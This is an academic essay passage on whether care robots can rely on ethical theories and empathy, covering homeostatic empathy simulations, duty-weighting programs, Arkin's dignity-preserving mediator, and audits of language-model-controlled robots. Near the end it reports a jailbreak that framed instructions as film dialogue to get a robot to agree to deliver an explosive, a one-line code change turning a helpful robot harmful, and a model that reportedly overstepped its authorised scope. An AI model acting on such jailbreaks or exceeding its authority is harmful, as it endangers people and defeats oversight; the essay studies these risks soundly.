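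Care ethicists are right to insist on more conversation, which will resolve many of these differences. But conversation does not settle whose decision stands if the pill is due in an hour and the resident, her daughter and the nurse still disagree. The usual rule in medicine is that a competent adult may refuse treatment, and someone else decides for her only if she is not competent. Even a very attentive robot would need this general principle about authority on a medication round.

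## Guidance from empathy and other moral emotions

A robot has to work out what a resident feels before it can respond to what she needs. The argument for letting robots go beyond their rules assumes that empathy would improve their decisions. But the word "empathy" covers several abilities, which would affect those decisions differently.

### What empathy would add at one bedside

Understanding another person's feelings (cognitive empathy) and sharing them (affective empathy) can each motivate someone to help. *Tool or Companion?*, a paper on the psychological risks of conversational AI, calls this motivation empathic concern. A machine can display empathy, for example by speaking softly, without understanding or caring about anything.

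Suppose a robot brings a resident her evening antibiotic. Her hands shake, and she tells it sharply to leave her alone. Last month a friend of hers died soon after starting a new medicine.

A robot with cognitive empathy could infer that she is frightened, not angry. Fear can make a refusal less than fully autonomous, and a frightened person needs a different conversation from someone who is tired of reminders. But knowing that she is frightened does not give the robot any reason to help her, since a swindler could use the same knowledge to exploit her.

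If a robot had affective empathy, her fear would disturb an internal state that the robot tries to keep steady. This would give it a reason to calm her, but also a reason to leave the room, since her fear would stop affecting it once it could no longer see her. Human carers sometimes withdraw from patients for much the same reason.

Empathic concern would give the robot the aim of making her better off, which it would keep in the corridor. It could offer to tell the nurse about her fear and come back later. A display of empathy would not by itself change what the robot does about the antibiotic. A gentle voice might get her to mention her friend, but the robot would then have to do something useful with what she said.

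Some definitions of robot empathy come close to describing only a display of empathy. Park and Whang (2022), in *Empathy in Human–Robot Interaction*, define it as recognising a person's emotions, thoughts and situation and responding in a way that elicits a positive perception. A robot that pleased the resident but left them untreated could meet that definition. By contrast, in seven written answers (8.3%) to a survey reported in *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, respondents asked for a robot that understands feelings but has none. One compared it to "an advanced personal assistant".

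### The sociopathy argument

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing antisocial robots*, think that a robot like this would be dangerous. Their argument, published in Science Robotics, can be set out in five steps:

1. AI systems are becoming powerful enough to make harmful decisions that nobody can reverse.
2. Work on artificial empathy has concentrated on reading people's feelings and performing suitable responses, and has neglected affect.
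3. A person who can read feelings but shares none of them is a sociopath, and other people's pain does not hold a sociopath back.
4. A machine with the same combination of abilities would tend to behave in the same way.
5. To share feelings, a machine must have some vulnerability of its own.

Christov-Moore and colleagues conclude that "artificially vulnerable, fully empathic AI" is necessary to protect people. An article from the University of Southern California's Dornsife college adds that AI may be worse than a human sociopath because it has no pain or fear of death to inhibit it, while sociopaths at least fear what could happen to them.

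The fourth step is the weakest. Sociopaths do harm because they want things for themselves, such as money or excitement, and don't care who they hurt to get them. A medication robot need not want anything for itself. Lack of feeling alone doesn't make it a sociopath, just as it doesn't make a smoke alarm one.

A defender of the argument could reply that any goal can lead a robot to harm people, just as greed can. If a robot's goal is to finish its round by nine o'clock, it may hurry a frightened resident because her fear does not count against finishing on time. This danger is real, but the natural remedy is to make her fear count in the robot's decisions, and it is not obvious that the robot must be vulnerable for this to work. Vulnerability could even make things worse by giving the robot an interest in its own survival, since self-interest is half of what makes sociopaths dangerous.

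### Machines with something to lose

In 2019, Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who also contributed to the Science Robotics paper, proposed building vulnerable machines that regulate their own bodily state, as living things do. An animal has to keep conditions such as its temperature and energy within a range that allows it to survive. Damasio thinks feelings arise from this regulation, which is called homeostasis. According to the summary in *Artificial consciousness*, homeostasis could give a machine a source of motivation and a way of evaluating its own behaviour, similar to feelings.

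Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, define an agent as vulnerable when its condition affects its ability to look after that condition. A care robot would meet this definition if its motors weakened as its battery drained, making the charger harder to reach. Ordinary care robots already go to their chargers when their batteries run low, but that alone doesn't make them vulnerable in the required sense.

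This only gives the robot a reason to look after itself, so Yoshida and Man tested what would make a self-regulating agent help another. In their simplest simulation, based on experiments with capuchin monkeys, one agent has access to food and its partner does not. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low, and only food restores it. The agent with the food either eats or passes the food to its partner at each step. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

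The agent learns to reduce its "drive", a measure of how far its state is from the preferred one:

D = −ln P,

where P is 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low. Low energy therefore gives a drive of about 3.0, and high energy one of about 0.05. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent:

- One responds only to its own drive.
- One can also see its partner's energy (cognitive empathy).
- One cannot see its partner's energy, but half of the partner's drive is added to its own (affective empathy).
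- One has both (full empathy).

In the last two versions, the agent's drive is D(self) + 0.5 × D(partner). If both agents are low, eating the food reduces this total from about 4.5 to 1.5, while passing the food to the partner reduces it only to 3.0. So the agent should eat first and then feed its partner.

Only the agents with affective or full empathy learned to keep both themselves and their partner alive. The agent that could see its partner's hunger but did not share it let the partner starve. The agent that shared the hunger without seeing it passed food often and indiscriminately, while the one with full empathy was better at passing food when its partner needed it. The results were similar when the agent had to carry food along a corridor. Agents with affective empathy also learned to share food on an open field where either agent could have an accident and be unable to move. In one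 run there, an agent fetched food for its stranded partner, which could then move again.

These results count against the idea that vulnerability alone leads to caring, and they support the claim that reading feelings is not enough. But they do not show that a robot must be vulnerable in order to care. In the first simulation, as Yoshida and Man point out, passing food never helps the agent's own energy, so a self-interested agent should always eat. The agent helps because of the extra term, which makes the partner's condition part of the agent's goal. An agent that needed no food, and whose only goal was to keep its partner's drive low, would pass the food at every step.

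Vulnerability might still help a robot to understand people. In a further experiment, Yoshida and Man's agents could see only an "expression" of each other's energy. Each agent learned which of its own expressions went with which energy level and used this to interpret its partner's. In the corridor, pairs lasted about 350 steps with cognitive empathy alone, 2,147 with affective empathy, and more than 2,600 with both. However, the method depends on both agents producing expressions in the same way, so a robot will not learn much about an old woman's fear of antibiotics from how it expresses its own overheating motor.

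The method is more promising where a robot's body does resemble a person's. *Evolving robot empathy towards humans with motor disabilities through artificial pain generation* describes a robot that maps the movement of a person's shoulder onto its own arm. If the mapped movement generates "synthetic pain", the robot changes what it is doing to avoid hurting the person. The synthetic pain is useful mainly because it predicts the person's pain.

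Building vulnerable machines would raise another moral problem if they could feel. *Artificial consciousness* reports the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's proposal for a moratorium on research into artificial consciousness until 2050, because a conscious machine might suffer. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* describes the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's view that it would be immoral to create a robot that can feel pain. If the shared state has to be felt, defenders of vulnerable machines may therefore have to create suffering in order to prevent it. Designers can avoid this if a number in a formula is enough, but they could then put the resident's distress into the formula without making the robot vulnerable.

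### Adding emotion to a calculation of duties

Other researchers have added emotions to a machine's decisions without giving it a vulnerable body. A group in Amsterdam started with a program that had no emotions. *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do* (Pontier and Hoorn, 2012) gives the duty of autonomy a weight of 1, non-maleficence 0.74 and beneficence 0.52. The program scores how well an action serves each duty, from −1 to 1, multiplies each score by the duty's weight and adds the results. An action that respects a fully autonomous decision gets 2 extra points.

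Pontier and Hoorn tried the program on six cases of refused treatment from Buchanan and Brock, who supplied the ethicists' answers.

| Reason for refusing | What the treatment would do | Score for trying again | Score for accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrational fear of medicines | Cure an infection that would probably kill him | 0.76 | −0.80 |
| Long-standing religious beliefs | Cure an infection that would probably kill him | 0.76 | 1.70 |
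| Long-standing religious beliefs | Prevent complications that would probably be mild | 0.13 | 2.37 |
| Untrue rumours that the drug is unsafe | Relieve some symptoms of a passing virus | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Belief that he does not have cancer | Give him a few more months of life | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| Resignation to being an outcast, probably from depression | Remove a large growth from his face | 0.04 | −0.04 |

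The higher score matches the ethicists' answer in every case, but two of these results are fragile. Without the extra points, the program would have tried again instead of accepting the first religious refusal. If beneficence had a weight of 0.49 instead of 0.52, the program would have accepted the refusal of the man with the growth. Six cases are too few to show that the weights would work for others.

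The frightened resident resembles the patient in the first row, so the program would probably try again with her, but it cannot work out what to say.

The group's later system, which Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, in *Moral Coppélia*, describe, is more helpful here because it asks what makes a decision autonomous. It multiplies two quantities. "Negative" autonomy is freedom from other people's control and depends on privacy and on mental and physical integrity. "Positive" autonomy is the ability to make a meaningful choice:

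positive autonomy = information × cognitive functioning × reflection.

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the resident has 0.5 for information, 0.9 for cognitive functioning and 0.4 for reflection, for a product of 0.18. If a nurse explains the antibiotic and lets her think about it, information might rise to 0.9 and reflection to 0.8, raising the product to about 0.65. Under this model, the robot therefore has a reason to arrange a conversation, which could make her decision more her own. Someone would have to estimate these numbers, but the formula at least includes factors that a nurse could improve.

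The system chooses an action using a weighted sum of how moral the action is, how far it serves the agent's own goals, and how close it is likely to bring the agent to its preferred emotions. Pontier and colleagues also include the agent's feelings of involvement with or distance from another person.

They tested versions of the system in several ways, including on two well-known thought experiments. In the trolley dilemma, you can divert a runaway trolley from five people to one by pulling a switch, and most people say they would. In the footbridge dilemma, you can save the five only by pushing a stranger in front of the trolley, and most people refuse. The moral part of the program could not account for this difference because it treats the cases as identical. With emotion added, the system gave the usual human answer to both.

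The researchers tested the model of autonomy on Dutch court cases about medical treatment. Its decisions agreed with the judges', including some that allowed coercion for the sake of the patient's long-term autonomy. Finally, 153 participants estimated how likely they were to make a criminal choice in four scenarios. The researchers fitted the model to half of the data and used it to predict the other half. It predicted best when it combined moral, rational and emotional factors.

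The tests with emotion show how well the system imitates people, including people who are considering a crime. This is useful for psychology, but it doesn't show that emotion would improve a robot's choices. In Pontier and colleagues' nursing version of the trolley problem, for example, one patient needs the toilet and five need to be fed. You might help the five, unless the one is your own young daughter. A parent could be forgiven for that exception, but a care home would not want a robot to favour one resident.

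The emotional part of the calculation also concerns the agent's own emotions, so it is not empathy in any of the senses above. If the robot preferred not to be shouted at, it would have a reason to avoid the frightened resident. Pontier and Hoorn recommend that moral reasoning always determine the final decision in medical decision support, but suggest giving it a little less weight in companion robots, noting that people often like naughty characters in entertainment. This advice is hard to apply to a companion robot that also delivers medication.

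The psychology behind these systems is disputed too. Pontier and colleagues draw on Jonathan Haidt, who argued that people often reach moral judgements first and find reasons afterwards, and on Joshua Greene, whose brain-imaging work linked answers to the footbridge dilemma with emotion. Mackenzie (2010), in *Emotions reflection and moral agency*, objects that both treat emotions as automatic reactions over which people have little reflective control. A nurse who notices that a patient irritates her can ask whether he deserves it, whereas the Amsterdam formula would only add her irritation to the sum. Butterfill, in teaching notes on moral psychology, considers emotion's effect on moral judgement "quite small" at best, although emotions may still provide raw material for ethical reasoning.

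### A robot that looks out for shame

Moral emotions, such as guilt, shame and compassion, are tied to right and wrong or to other people's welfare. The roboticist Ronald Arkin used a numerical version of guilt to restrict a military robot's weapons. In *Preserving Dignity in Patient Caregiver Relationships Using Moral Emotions and Robots* (2014), Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen planned to adapt this work for people with early Parkinson's disease.

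Parkinson's can stiffen the facial muscles into what clinicians call a mask. Carers, including professionals, may then mistake a warm, alert patient for someone cold, depressed or mentally slow. If they ask fewer friendly questions, the patient may withdraw, which seems to confirm their impression. Arkin and colleagues wanted a robot to be present when a carer and patient talk, to help the carer understand the patient.

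Their design has an ethical governor, which blocks or changes unethical actions, and an ethical adaptor, which adjusts the robot's behaviour using moral emotions. The adaptor calculates how much empathy the robot should express:

empathy = a × (β − θ).

Here β is how strongly the situation calls for empathy, θ is the robot's threshold and a, between 0 and 1, reflects how necessary a response is. With β at 0.8, θ at 0.3 and a at 0.6, the result is 0.3. The robot would express this through speech, movement and how close it stands.

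In *Towards a Robot Computational Model to Preserve Dignity in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Pettinati and Arkin (2015) instead have the robot estimate how much shame the patient feels and how much empathy the carer shows. Suppose a patient says he felt "ostracised" at a wedding because people stared at his tremor, and his doctor replies with a question about the dose. The shame estimate rises while the empathy estimate stays at zero. When the gap between them exceeds a set limit, the robot gives the doctor a subtle nonverbal cue. If she then says that the wedding sounds lonely, or praises how he coped, the gap narrows.

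The estimate of shame combines several signs. The word "ostracised" and a worsening tremor count towards a lack of acceptance. Averted eyes and words like "nervous" count towards feeling out of place. Anger may indicate that the carer has ridiculed the patient. Pettinati and Arkin also want to avoid too much empathy, and leave the exact limits to later studies with patients and experts.

This robot needs no feelings of its own. It has a limited form of cognitive empathy and an aim that its designers chose, and sharing the patient's shame would probably not make it more useful. It is more likely to do harm by misjudging the patient's emotions. For example, Arkin and colleagues say the Parkinson's mask includes an unbroken stare, so a patient who is deeply ashamed may not avert his eyes. Heart rate and skin signals may not be reliable either, because the evidence that they can distinguish emotions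 came from healthy people.

*A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Pettinati and Arkin, 2018) replaced the single gap with six problems that the robot should detect, including an inattentive or aggressive carer, a very negative patient, and a carer who fails to respond to the patient's distress. The robot picks the most important problem and chooses among several ways of addressing it, or does nothing if there is no problem. As some evidence that robots can help in tense conversations, Pettinati and Arkin cite a study in which a robot responded to an insult during a group task and repaired the insulted person's feelings towards the person who insulted them. But they were still setting up the study to validate their own model.

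In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin (2015) describe the governor they designed to protect the dignity of both patient and caregiver. Shim explains in *Intervening Ethical Governor* that the team put it on a humanoid robot, filmed simulated conversations in which the robot intervened, and interviewed people aged 60 or over about the films. Their answers helped the team improve the robot's rules and behaviour. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Robots could act as ethical mediators between patients and caregivers*, the planned changes included less accusatory wording and the use of physiological data.

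This was a reasonable first test of whether older people find the interventions appropriate, but it could not show whether a real carer would treat a patient better afterwards. It also tested rules for intervening, not the model that compares shame with empathy, so it cannot show whether modelling moral emotions improves the robot's decisions.

### Whether empathy is a good guide

The psychologist Paul Bloom and the philosopher Jesse Prinz argue that empathy is a poor guide even for people, because it favours those who are near, attractive or similar to us. Bloom discusses an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues about a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment. Participants asked to imagine her feelings were much more likely to move her up the waiting list, ahead of children with greater need.

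A robot on a medication round faces a smaller version of this choice when one resident is crying and another is waiting quietly for his insulin. Designers could program the robot to give every resident equal weight, which they can't do with a nurse. But a robot that responds to visible distress will still favour people whose distress is easy to detect. A man whose face shows little emotion because of Parkinson's would get less attention than his more expressive neighbour, so the robot would repeat the mistake that Arkin's group wanted to correct.

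Bloom's objection applies mainly to affective empathy. He favours compassion guided by reasoning, which is closer to empathic concern, and his argument does not count against a robot working out who is frightened. Prinz thinks other emotions, such as guilt and anger, support morality more than empathy does. Guilt would be more useful than anger in a care robot. A robot with something like Arkin's guilt model could become slower to enter a bathroom after needlessly walking in on a resident there.

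The philosopher Jeanette Kennett asks whether moral agency needs empathy. She points out that many autistic people find it hard to tell what others feel, yet are conscientious and care about doing right. She contrasts them with psychopaths, who may read people well but not care. In her view, which is Kantian, psychopaths lack concern for moral reasons.

Kennett's critics reply that people who have difficulty reading others' feelings can still care about them, and that many autistic people are distressed when they learn that someone is suffering. If so, her example shows that a person can be moral with limited cognitive empathy, but not that a person can be moral without any feeling for others. Even on Kennett's view, a robot would need to be moved by moral reasons, and explaining how a machine could be moved by reasons is no easier than explaining how it could feel compassion. Designers can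 learn from her comparison that skill in reading people is a bad measure of how well someone will treat them.

A robot that acts concerned but feels nothing may also deceive people. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh disagrees. He argues that we cannot inspect other people's feelings either, so we judge people by how they appear and behave. On his view, a convincing enough appearance of emotion may allow a robot to take part in our moral life. He agrees with Christov-Moore and colleagues that a robot that merely followed rules would resemble a psychopath, but thinks the appearance of emotion could remedy this.

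Coeckelbergh is right that we rely on appearances, but we do so because we can usually predict something about what a person will do next from her expressions. A nurse who looks worried about a resident will probably check on her again. In a robot, one program may produce the worried voice while another decides whether to call anyone. If the robot says "I'm worried about you" and then logs the missed antibiotic for someone to read on Thursday, it has misled the resident about what it will do. A robot that says it will tell the nurse in an hour, and does so, avoids this problem whether or not it feels anything.

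Another option is to leave empathy to people. *Heartless Rulez!* considers limiting AI to assisting tasks because it cannot fill the "empathy gap", but warns that people in teams that use AI this way have made it a scapegoat. People also may not want every kind of warmth from a robot. In *Physical Touch from a Robot Caregiver*, a crowdsourced study with 163 participants, Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo (2022) found that people preferred a robot's touch when it served a practical task rather than when it was meant to comfort.

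### Warm words and good decisions

Chatbots are now very good at expressing empathy in writing. *AI Chatbots Versus Human Healthcare Professionals*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Howcroft and colleagues, reviewed 15 studies. Chatbots were rated more empathetic than the professionals in 13 of them. The studies relied on written text, and the raters were often not the patients concerned.

This is good evidence against the idea that a machine's sympathy must sound hollow. Sounding kind also has some practical value, because the frightened resident is more likely to mention her friend to a robot that does. But the raters judged how the replies sounded, and a kind reply can contain a bad decision. "I completely understand, and you don't have to take anything you're not comfortable with" might score well for empathy, though it leaves her infection untreated and her fear unexplored. She might be better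 off hearing "Please don't stop this one. I'm asking the nurse to come and talk to you," even if that reply scored lower.

A written exchange also leaves out much of what makes a carer's choice hard, such as the fact that time spent comforting one patient can delay another's insulin. To find out whether empathy improves decisions, researchers would have to give robots the same tone and rules, vary only what they understand about a resident or how much weight they give to her distress, and compare the outcomes for her and the other residents.

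*Empathy for and From Embodied Robots* (2025), an interdisciplinary review, considers both how people react when robots seem to empathise with them and how people empathise with robots. It begins with HitchBOT, a cute hitchhiking robot whose destruction shocked many people. The review also considers how to engineer robots that elicit empathy. On a medication round, such a robot could undermine a resident's autonomy. If it droops its head when she refuses her antibiotic, she may swallow it to cheer the robot up, and the nurse may never hear about her friend.

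## Whether machine ethics can be relied on

The argument for letting robots act beyond their rules ends with the claim that engineers can make the guidance from ethical theories and empathy reliable enough. Critics reject this for three reasons that are easy to confuse. Some think machines cannot be moral agents, so nothing they do amounts to ethical judgement. Some think the systems built so far are not dependable. Others think people should keep these decisions for themselves even if a machine would make them well. Better engineering could answer the second objection, but probably not the other two.

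### Moral agency and good conduct

The philosopher Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that people who try to build ethics into machines misunderstand what ethics is. He draws on Raimond Gaita, who sees a moral dilemma as a problem for a particular person rather than a puzzle with the same answer for everyone. BioEdge (2025), summarising the argument, gives the example of a son making a decision about his father. A stranger with the same facts would face a different decision, and a machine could copy a good son's behaviour without being able to act as a son. Sparrow also thinks that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person making it, and that machines have no such life and cannot feel remorse.

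Sparrow's argument is persuasive about a son at his father's bedside, but less so about a medication round, where a temporary nurse who has never met the resident can still decide well whether to mention a missed pill again. The argument is stronger when a resident asks the robot whether she should go on taking a drug that makes her miserable. She is asking for more than facts, and the robot should probably pass that question to a person.

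One of the two objections to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, and that it takes abilities robots lack, such as moral imagination. This objection was stronger when robots worked from lists of rules. Language models don't, so a critic now has to show that learning can't supply the missing abilities either.

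Their other objection is that a robot would not act for the right reasons, even if its choices always matched those of a good person. Suppose a nurse reports a missed pill only to get a colleague into trouble. The resident is helped as much as if the nurse had meant well, but we think worse of the nurse. On this view, a robot's help is also defective, because the robot has no moral reasons at all. The defect seems serious when a machine kills someone, since we may owe it to that person to have somebody weigh his life first. It seems minor when a machine offers a second reminder, and restraining a confused resident lies somewhere in between.

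Supererogation, or doing more than duty requires, may also not apply to machines. A robot programmed to comfort crying residents is doing its job when it comforts them. If a robot stays with a crying resident without being programmed to, that looks more like a fault than generosity. A generous person also chooses to help when they could have walked on without doing wrong, and it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a robot.

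Designers can compare what the robot does with what the care home owes its residents, without relying on machine ethics. For example, a home might allow the robot to stay with a resident for up to ten minutes if no one else's medicine is due. The resident then gets more than the home owes her, and any credit goes to the people who allowed it.

A robot does not need to be a moral agent for most good conduct. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, Anderson and Anderson say that their machines lack the qualities that make people morally responsible. They count this as an advantage, because the blame for bad behaviour then falls on the people who designed and built the machine. Unlike a nurse, a robot that breaks a rule cannot explain itself or accept the consequences, so someone has to be ready beforehand to answer for it.

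### Narrow successes

In *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, Sharkey (2017) examined what researchers had built rather than what might be possible in principle. Her examples include Winfield's hole-avoiding robots, the Andersons' medication programs and Arkin's ethical governor for military robots, which he had tested only in simulated missions. She found very few attempts to train a machine to be good. In one, by Riedl and Harrison, a program learned from crowd workers' stories about fetching a drug from a pharmacy. It earned a reward for each step that fitted the stories and a penalty for each that did not, and it learned to get the drug legitimately instead of stealing it. But people had chosen the situation and designed the rewards.

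All these systems operated in constrained settings. Sharkey also reports an objection by Miller and colleagues that a machine makes an ethical decision only if it can reconsider the decision afterwards and change itself to do better. Winfield's robots cannot do this because they keep no record of their past decisions.

Sharkey thinks that researchers use the word "ethical" too freely. She reserves moral competence for ambiguous situations in which someone has to interpret what is happening between people, and she regards keeping a robot out of a hole as a matter of safety. She would describe the Andersons' work as patient reminders. She is right that avoiding the hole is a safety matter, but whether to keep reminding a competent adult who has said no is an ethical question. Her concern about language still matters in practice, because care staff who hear that a robot is ethical may trust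 it with decisions outside the narrow area in which it works and forget that they remain responsible for what it does.

Given the state of the field, she considers whether to try to build better ethical robots or to keep robots out of roles that demand moral understanding. She sees some value in both but thinks the second is more responsible. It would rule robots out of many jobs, including supervising children and caring for older people. She points out that even a robot bartender has to decide whom to stop serving.

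Her evidence supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. If a system works only in a narrow setting, people should use it only in that setting, which might still be in a care home. A robot that can only remind, log or call a nurse needs to recognise when a resident's problem falls outside those three options, but it doesn't need to understand everything about old age.

The evidence also predates capable language models. A robot that runs on one will respond to almost any request, so its designers now face the problem of fluent answers in situations where nobody has tested it, rather than Sharkey's problem of a system that works in only one kind of situation.

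### One changed line of code

A robot that makes good decisions may stop making them after someone alters it. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) demonstrates this with two NAO humanoid robots and a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two marked positions on the floor stood for the cups. One robot played the human and had to guess the winning position. The other robot was the human's assistant and knew the answer.

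The assistant used the "human's" walking direction to predict which position she was approaching. It then considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either position, or pointing to either one. It predicted the result of each action for itself and for her, assuming she would go wherever it pointed. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the single line of code that evaluated these results.

| Version | What it seeks | If the "human" heads for the winning position | If she heads for the losing position |
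|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The best result for her | Does nothing | Waves and points to the winning position |
| Competitive | The best result for itself | Goes there and blocks her | Goes to the winning position and lets her lose |
| Aggressive | The worst result for her | Points to the losing position | Does nothing |

The aggressive version only reverses the sign of the score for the "human". As Vanderelst and Winfield say, this is hardly surprising, because helping someone and harming her both depend on predicting what she will do and knowing what she wants. The experiment shows that a small change can switch a robot of this design from helping to harming, but not how often anyone would make that change.

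Someone could also quickly delete a simpler robot's rule to report missed pills, but that robot would only stop helping. A robot that can identify which residents trust it and what frightens them could do harm much more effectively.

Vanderelst and Winfield describe three ways an ethical robot could come to behave unethically. A manufacturer might build in behaviour that exploits vulnerable users. A user or technician might choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. A hacker might gain access to the ethical rules, perhaps in a whole fleet of robots at once. Vanderelst and Winfield suggest encrypting the rules, or having the robot check them against a secure server and run without explicit ethics if the check fails. They doubt that these measures would stop a determined attacker who could steal the keys, and conclude that it is seriously doubtful whether safety-critical robots should be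 given ethical decision-making at all.

They propose preventing bad settings by having no adjustable settings, which conflicts with Ramanayake and Nallur's proposal that care homes tune a robot's character. However, none of the wellbeing settings in Ramanayake and Nallur's simulation would have let the robot merely log a missed dose of insulin. A designer can therefore let people adjust how a robot handles a painkiller while preventing them from changing some other decisions, although a hacker who can rewrite the program could also remove that limit.

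### Robots that run on language models

If a language model controls the robot, the model's priorities come from its training rather than from code someone wrote to score outcomes, so people have to discover them by testing. Three studies from 2026 tried to do this in different ways.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether models contradict themselves. They wrote four scenarios. In one, which could easily arise in a care home, a woman with dementia in her last days wakes every morning asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. For each scenario, they wrote three questions in the style of each of three ethical theories (deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics). They put the resulting 36 prompts to three small open models, which gave 108 responses. Human annotators and other AI agents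 then translated the responses into modal logic, which can express that something is obligatory or permissible, and looked for conflicts between responses to the same scenario under the same theory.

The paper reports contradiction rates of up to 78%. That figure covers seven of the nine pairs of responses about the woman with dementia under deontology. In the results as a whole, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%. (The paper's overall averages for utilitarianism and virtue ethics, 22% and about 14%, are higher than its figures for the separate scenarios imply, which are 19% and 8%.)

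Even 18% may be too high, because the questions about each scenario differed in more than wording. One says that lying to the mother violates a universal duty to tell the truth, and another says that telling her the truth puts a rigid rule above the duty to protect her. Both then ask, "Is this morally correct?", but about opposite actions. In the worked example, the model replied both times that the matter was complex. In one reply the answer depended on motivations and consequences, and in the other on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a conflict because the two conditions are not equivalent, but most people would not call it a contradiction.

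Sensitivity to framing would still matter on a ward. A daughter might tell the robot her mother is "refusing her heart medicine", while the mother says she is "taking a break from those dizzy pills". If the robot's decision depends on who speaks to it first, the staff can't rely on it. To test this properly, researchers would need to keep the question the same and record what the robot does.

Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, told four models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite) that they controlled a robot that could help only one side first, and asked them to choose. The nine scenarios, set in care, education and public services, pitted many people against few, young against old, or high status against low. In care, for example, the robot had to choose between three residents and one for dementia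 therapy, and between a chief executive and a homeless patient for a rehabilitation session. They tested each model on every scenario in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico, using four styles of prompt and 100 runs of each combination, for a total of 57,600 decisions.

They compared the results with the Moral Machine experiment, in which people around the world decided whom a self-driving car should spare. On a scale from 0 to 1 across 117 countries, for example, the preference for sparing more people is 0.68 in the United States and 0 in Japan, the weakest of all. If a model followed such differences, it should favour the larger group more often in its American answers than in its Japanese ones. Ng and Kasneci checked this for every pair of countries and calculated

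τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs,

where ties count only in the total. A perfect match would score 1. The overall result was 0.086, and only Mistral Large did much better, at 0.315. Telling the models to reason step by step lowered the score to −0.079. Adding examples of local attitudes raised it to 0.319, but those examples described the tendencies that the test was looking for, so the gain may partly show that models can take a hint.

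A low score on this test is not necessarily a fault. A robot that ignored wealth and fame in every country would get no credit for it, though many people would want that in a care home. It is also unclear whether attitudes to fatal car crashes show who should get the first therapy session. Ng and Kasneci say that their benchmark describes what populations tend to prefer, not what robots should do.

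Their more worrying results do not depend on the benchmark. In the American status scenarios, DeepSeek R1 chose the higher-status person about 3% of the time and Gemini 90%. A resident's place in the queue could therefore depend on which model the home had bought. GPT-4o tended to favour the homeless patient over the chief executive in the care scenario, but a celebrity over an ordinary traveller when rebooking tickets. In just over half of the combinations of model, scenario, country and prompt, the model made the same choice all 100 times, so repeating a test would not reveal that the choice was open to dispute.

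Ng and Kasneci tested older models on text scenarios in which option A was always the larger, younger or higher-status side. They checked for bias towards the first option by subtracting the same small amount from every rate, which could hardly have changed the order of the countries. Swapping the options would have been a better check, but they leave a full version of that test to later work.

The models also could not refuse the choice or toss a coin. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) included the option of a random choice. They adapted earlier studies of people to test 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. In their scenario, two patients need the same kidney. One has no history of harmful behaviour, while the other has, for instance, drunk heavily. They asked each model how responsible the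 second patient is and who should get the kidney, or whether to decide at random.

People and models gave almost identical ratings of responsibility for the behaviour, averaging 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5. But 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful history, compared with 9.4% of responses from models with extended reasoning and 24.7% from models without it. Most models chose at random nearly every time. The models also rated a decision based on the patient's behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 against 3.9. Hosseini and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that when a model rated the patient as highly responsible, its reasoning usually mentioned this before setting it aside for the sake of fairness. They conclude that the models follow a different norm of fairness from most people, rather than being inconsistent.

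This shows that a model's agreement with a moral judgement is a poor guide to how it will act. It is not evidence that the models choose badly, since many doctors would prefer the models' norm. A nurse who hears a robot agree that a resident caused her own fall by ignoring advice might expect it to help the others first, but predicting what it will do requires testing its actions as well as its opinions. The main pattern had exceptions. One model almost always chose the patient without the harmful history, and another gave the kidney to the other patient about a fifth of the time.

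A physical robot adds problems that none of these studies covers. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), an account of a paper in Science Robotics, explains why safety training for chatbots does not transfer easily to robots. A chatbot can usually refuse a request for bomb-making instructions wherever it comes from. For a robot, the same action can be harmless or dangerous depending on what is in the room, as when it pours hot water into a mug or onto someone's hand. People can also get these systems to ignore their safeguards. In one case, researchers framed their instructions as film dialogue and got a robot's chatbot to agree to deliver an explosive device.

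Newer models may not remove the problem. A September 2026 Reuters article, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which reportedly did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the report is right, it matters for any robot that uses such a model to plan its actions, because a robot permitted to bend some rules must still stay within its authority. But we can't infer from it how often a care robot would overstep, since a software agent with many tools has far more ways to do so than a robot that can only remind, log and call.

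### Reasons to delegate

Even if engineers solve all these problems, van Wynsberghe and Robbins, in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, think machine ethicists would still need a good reason to give machines moral decisions. They examine six reasons: such machines are inevitable, they would prevent harm, the public needs them to trust robots, they would prevent people from using robots immorally, they would reason better than humans, and building them would teach us about morality. They find all six inadequate and argue that nobody should develop such machines commercially until someone offers better reasons.

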